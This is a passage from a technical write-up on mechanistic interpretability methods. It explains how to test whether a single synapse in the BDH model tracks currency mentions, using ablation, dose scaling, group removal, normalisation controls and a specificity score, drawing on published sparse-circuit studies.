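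Joint edits don't always work better. On Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing both places produced it in none. These results show that changing a recurrent state can change what a model writes, but the best place to edit depends on the architecture. The edits targeted concepts spread across the state, so the results don't measure how much a single entry matters.

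### When removing the synapse does harm

If removing the synapse makes currency names less likely, the tester has to rule out general damage to the model. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), which studies how a language model's earlier answers influence its later ones, checks for such damage after removing a direction from the model's internal state. It measures prediction error on ordinary text, accuracy on a broad knowledge test, and the model's answers to each question asked on its own. A knowledge test wouldn't work on Pathway's translation model, but the tester can measure that model's loss on speeches that mention no currency.

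Loss is better than accuracy for detecting general damage. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the super weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity (the exponential of its loss) rose 4,400-fold. Its accuracy on a four-option test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, because a badly damaged model can still rank the right answer first.

Removing synapses can also do harm by putting the model in a state that ordinary text would never produce. This is unlikely when removing one synapse but may happen when removing thousands at once. The replacement value can matter too. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units in an image classifier to their average did more harm than setting them to zero. For a group of synapses, the tester can try both zero and the values from a similar sentence without a currency. If the effect appears with only one of these, it probably depends on the replacement.

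Removing the currency group can also strengthen everything else, because LayerNorm rescales what remains to a standard size. Suppose the group contributes a vector of length 3 to the attention result and everything else contributes one of length 4, at a right angle to it. The total length is 5. Removing the group leaves 4, which LayerNorm then enlarges by a quarter.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that this kind of rescaling can make a test's results look better than they should. Drori removed most of a transformer's components and looked for a small set that could still do a task. The set had to be much larger when the normalisation kept the scale it had in the intact model. Tests on BDH should run the edit both ways, with the original scale to isolate the effect of the missing information and with normal rescaling to see how the edited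 model would behave.

If the harm remains after these checks, restoring particular neurons can show how it reaches the output. After removing the super weight from Llama-7B, Yu and colleagues restored the one very large activation that the weight normally produces. Average accuracy rose from 35% to about 50%, so that activation accounted for roughly 42% of the lost accuracy. In BDH, the tester could remove the currency synapse and then restore the affected neurons in y, a few at a time.

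### Varying the dose

Removing a synapse tests only one change in its strength. The tester can also multiply its contribution by a factor α, where 0 removes it, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. If the model uses the synapse to recognise that a currency is relevant, lowering α should make currency names less likely and raising it should make them more likely. If any change to the synapse simply disrupts the model, both lowering and raising α will make currency names less likely.

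A simple formula separates these two patterns. Let Δ(α) be the change in log-probability at dose α:

```
Δ(α) ≈ a · (α − 1) − b · (α − 1)²

a =  ( Δ(2) − Δ(0) ) / 2        effect that follows the dose
b = −( Δ(2) + Δ(0) ) / 2        harm from a change in either direction
```

With invented results for two groups of synapses:

| Group | Removed, Δ(0) | Doubled, Δ(2) | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
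| Currency synapses | −0.70 | +0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Random synapses | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |

Changing the currency group has a clear effect that varies with the dose, while changing the random group only does damage. Dai and colleagues' results show the same contrast in BERT. If we calculate a and b from percentage changes instead of log-probabilities, a is about 30 for their knowledge neurons and 0.1 for the highly active neurons, while b is small for both (−1.1 and 1.4).

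The value of b can overstate the damage. A word that already has a probability of 90% can't gain much, and LayerNorm limits the effect of a large synapse, so raising a useful synapse may help less than removing it harms. The tester should use several doses between 0 and 2 times the normal value. An effect that appears only at ten times the normal value would show that the synapse can push the model towards currencies, but not that it normally does.

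### Removing groups of synapses

Removing synapses as a group can show whether they compensate for one another. Suppose that removing each of the 1,600 currency synapses separately gives effects that add up to −250, while removing them together gives −700. The joint effect is nearly three times the sum of the separate effects, so the remaining synapses compensate when only one is removed. If both totals were near zero, and the edit was large enough to detect, redundancy within the group could not explain the lack of an effect.

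Studies of image classifiers also reached different conclusions when they removed units singly and in groups. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes work by Amjad and colleagues, who confirmed Morcos and colleagues' results when they removed one unit at a time. When they removed many units together, selectivity appeared to be mildly beneficial.

The closest precedent for testing a group in a language model is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could still perform the task. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary transformers with the same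 overall loss.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Like translating a currency name, this requires the model to carry information from earlier text to the output. The circuit for this task has only 12 components and 9 connections. Two neurons detect the opening mark and record whether it is single or double, and an attention head later copies that information to the end of the text.

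Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were sufficient and necessary for a task. When they fixed every component outside a circuit at its average value, the model could still do the task. When they removed only the circuit, performance dropped severely. The first test is a stricter test of sufficiency than raising one synapse, because the circuit must do the task alone. It isn't a realistic standard for the currency group, since translating a sentence takes much more than detecting that it mentions a currency.

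Drori reproduced the main finding that sparse models tend to have smaller circuits, but found that a circuit can pass such tests without reflecting how the model works. In a nonsense task, the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when". The search still found a circuit of about 30 components that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 components for choosing "he" or "she". Some components also changed roles when others were removed, including one that distinguished questions from statements only in the reduced model.

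The search in these experiments chose components because they produced the desired output, so it could select combinations that worked by accident. A tester can avoid this in BDH by choosing the currency group for its selectivity on one set of texts, then removing it and measuring the effect on a different set. They should also check that the remaining neurons still respond to the same things after the group is removed.

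### Checking specificity on ordinary text

The sentence frames compare currencies with two alternatives, but the synapse may affect many other kinds of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) developed a broader test for single learned weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They remove a weight, find the tokens whose predictions change most, and have a language model write a rule describing when the weight matters. They then test whether the rule accounts for the harm that removing the weight causes on new text.

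The same method would work for the currency synapse, with "this passage mentions a currency" as the rule. The tester removes the synapse throughout a large text and measures the rise in loss. They then restore it only in the passages that fit the rule, and finally only in the others. Here is an example with invented numbers:

```
removed everywhere:                   loss rises by 10 units
restored only in currency passages:   loss rises by 2      recovery = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8
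restored only in other passages:      loss rises by 9      inverse  = 1 − 9/10 = 0.1

score = smaller of 0.8 and ( 1 − 0.1 ) = 0.8
```

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim require a score of at least 0.75. They also require that the rule cover no more than half the text, because a rule covering everything would always recover the full effect. In this example, the synapse passes because it is mostly useful in passages about currencies. A synapse could respond to many unrelated texts and still pass if those responses made little difference to the model's predictions.

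The table shows the share of non-zero weights that passed in each of four models. The stricter test required reliable results across ten more text samples.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

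In the ordinary models, nearly all the apparent successes disappeared on new text. The effects were also tiny. Removing one of the clearest examples, a weight in Gao and colleagues' model that matters for the Python words "import" and "from", raised the average loss by only 0.0004. The rules could describe only nearby tokens, so the method may have missed weights that respond to meaning.

BDH falls between these two kinds of model, because its activity is sparse but training doesn't force its weights to be. Its synapses are also temporary records rather than learned weights, so these percentages can't be used to predict how many would pass. They do suggest that a tester should expect single synapses to have very small effects, and should confirm any that look specific on text that wasn't used to find them.
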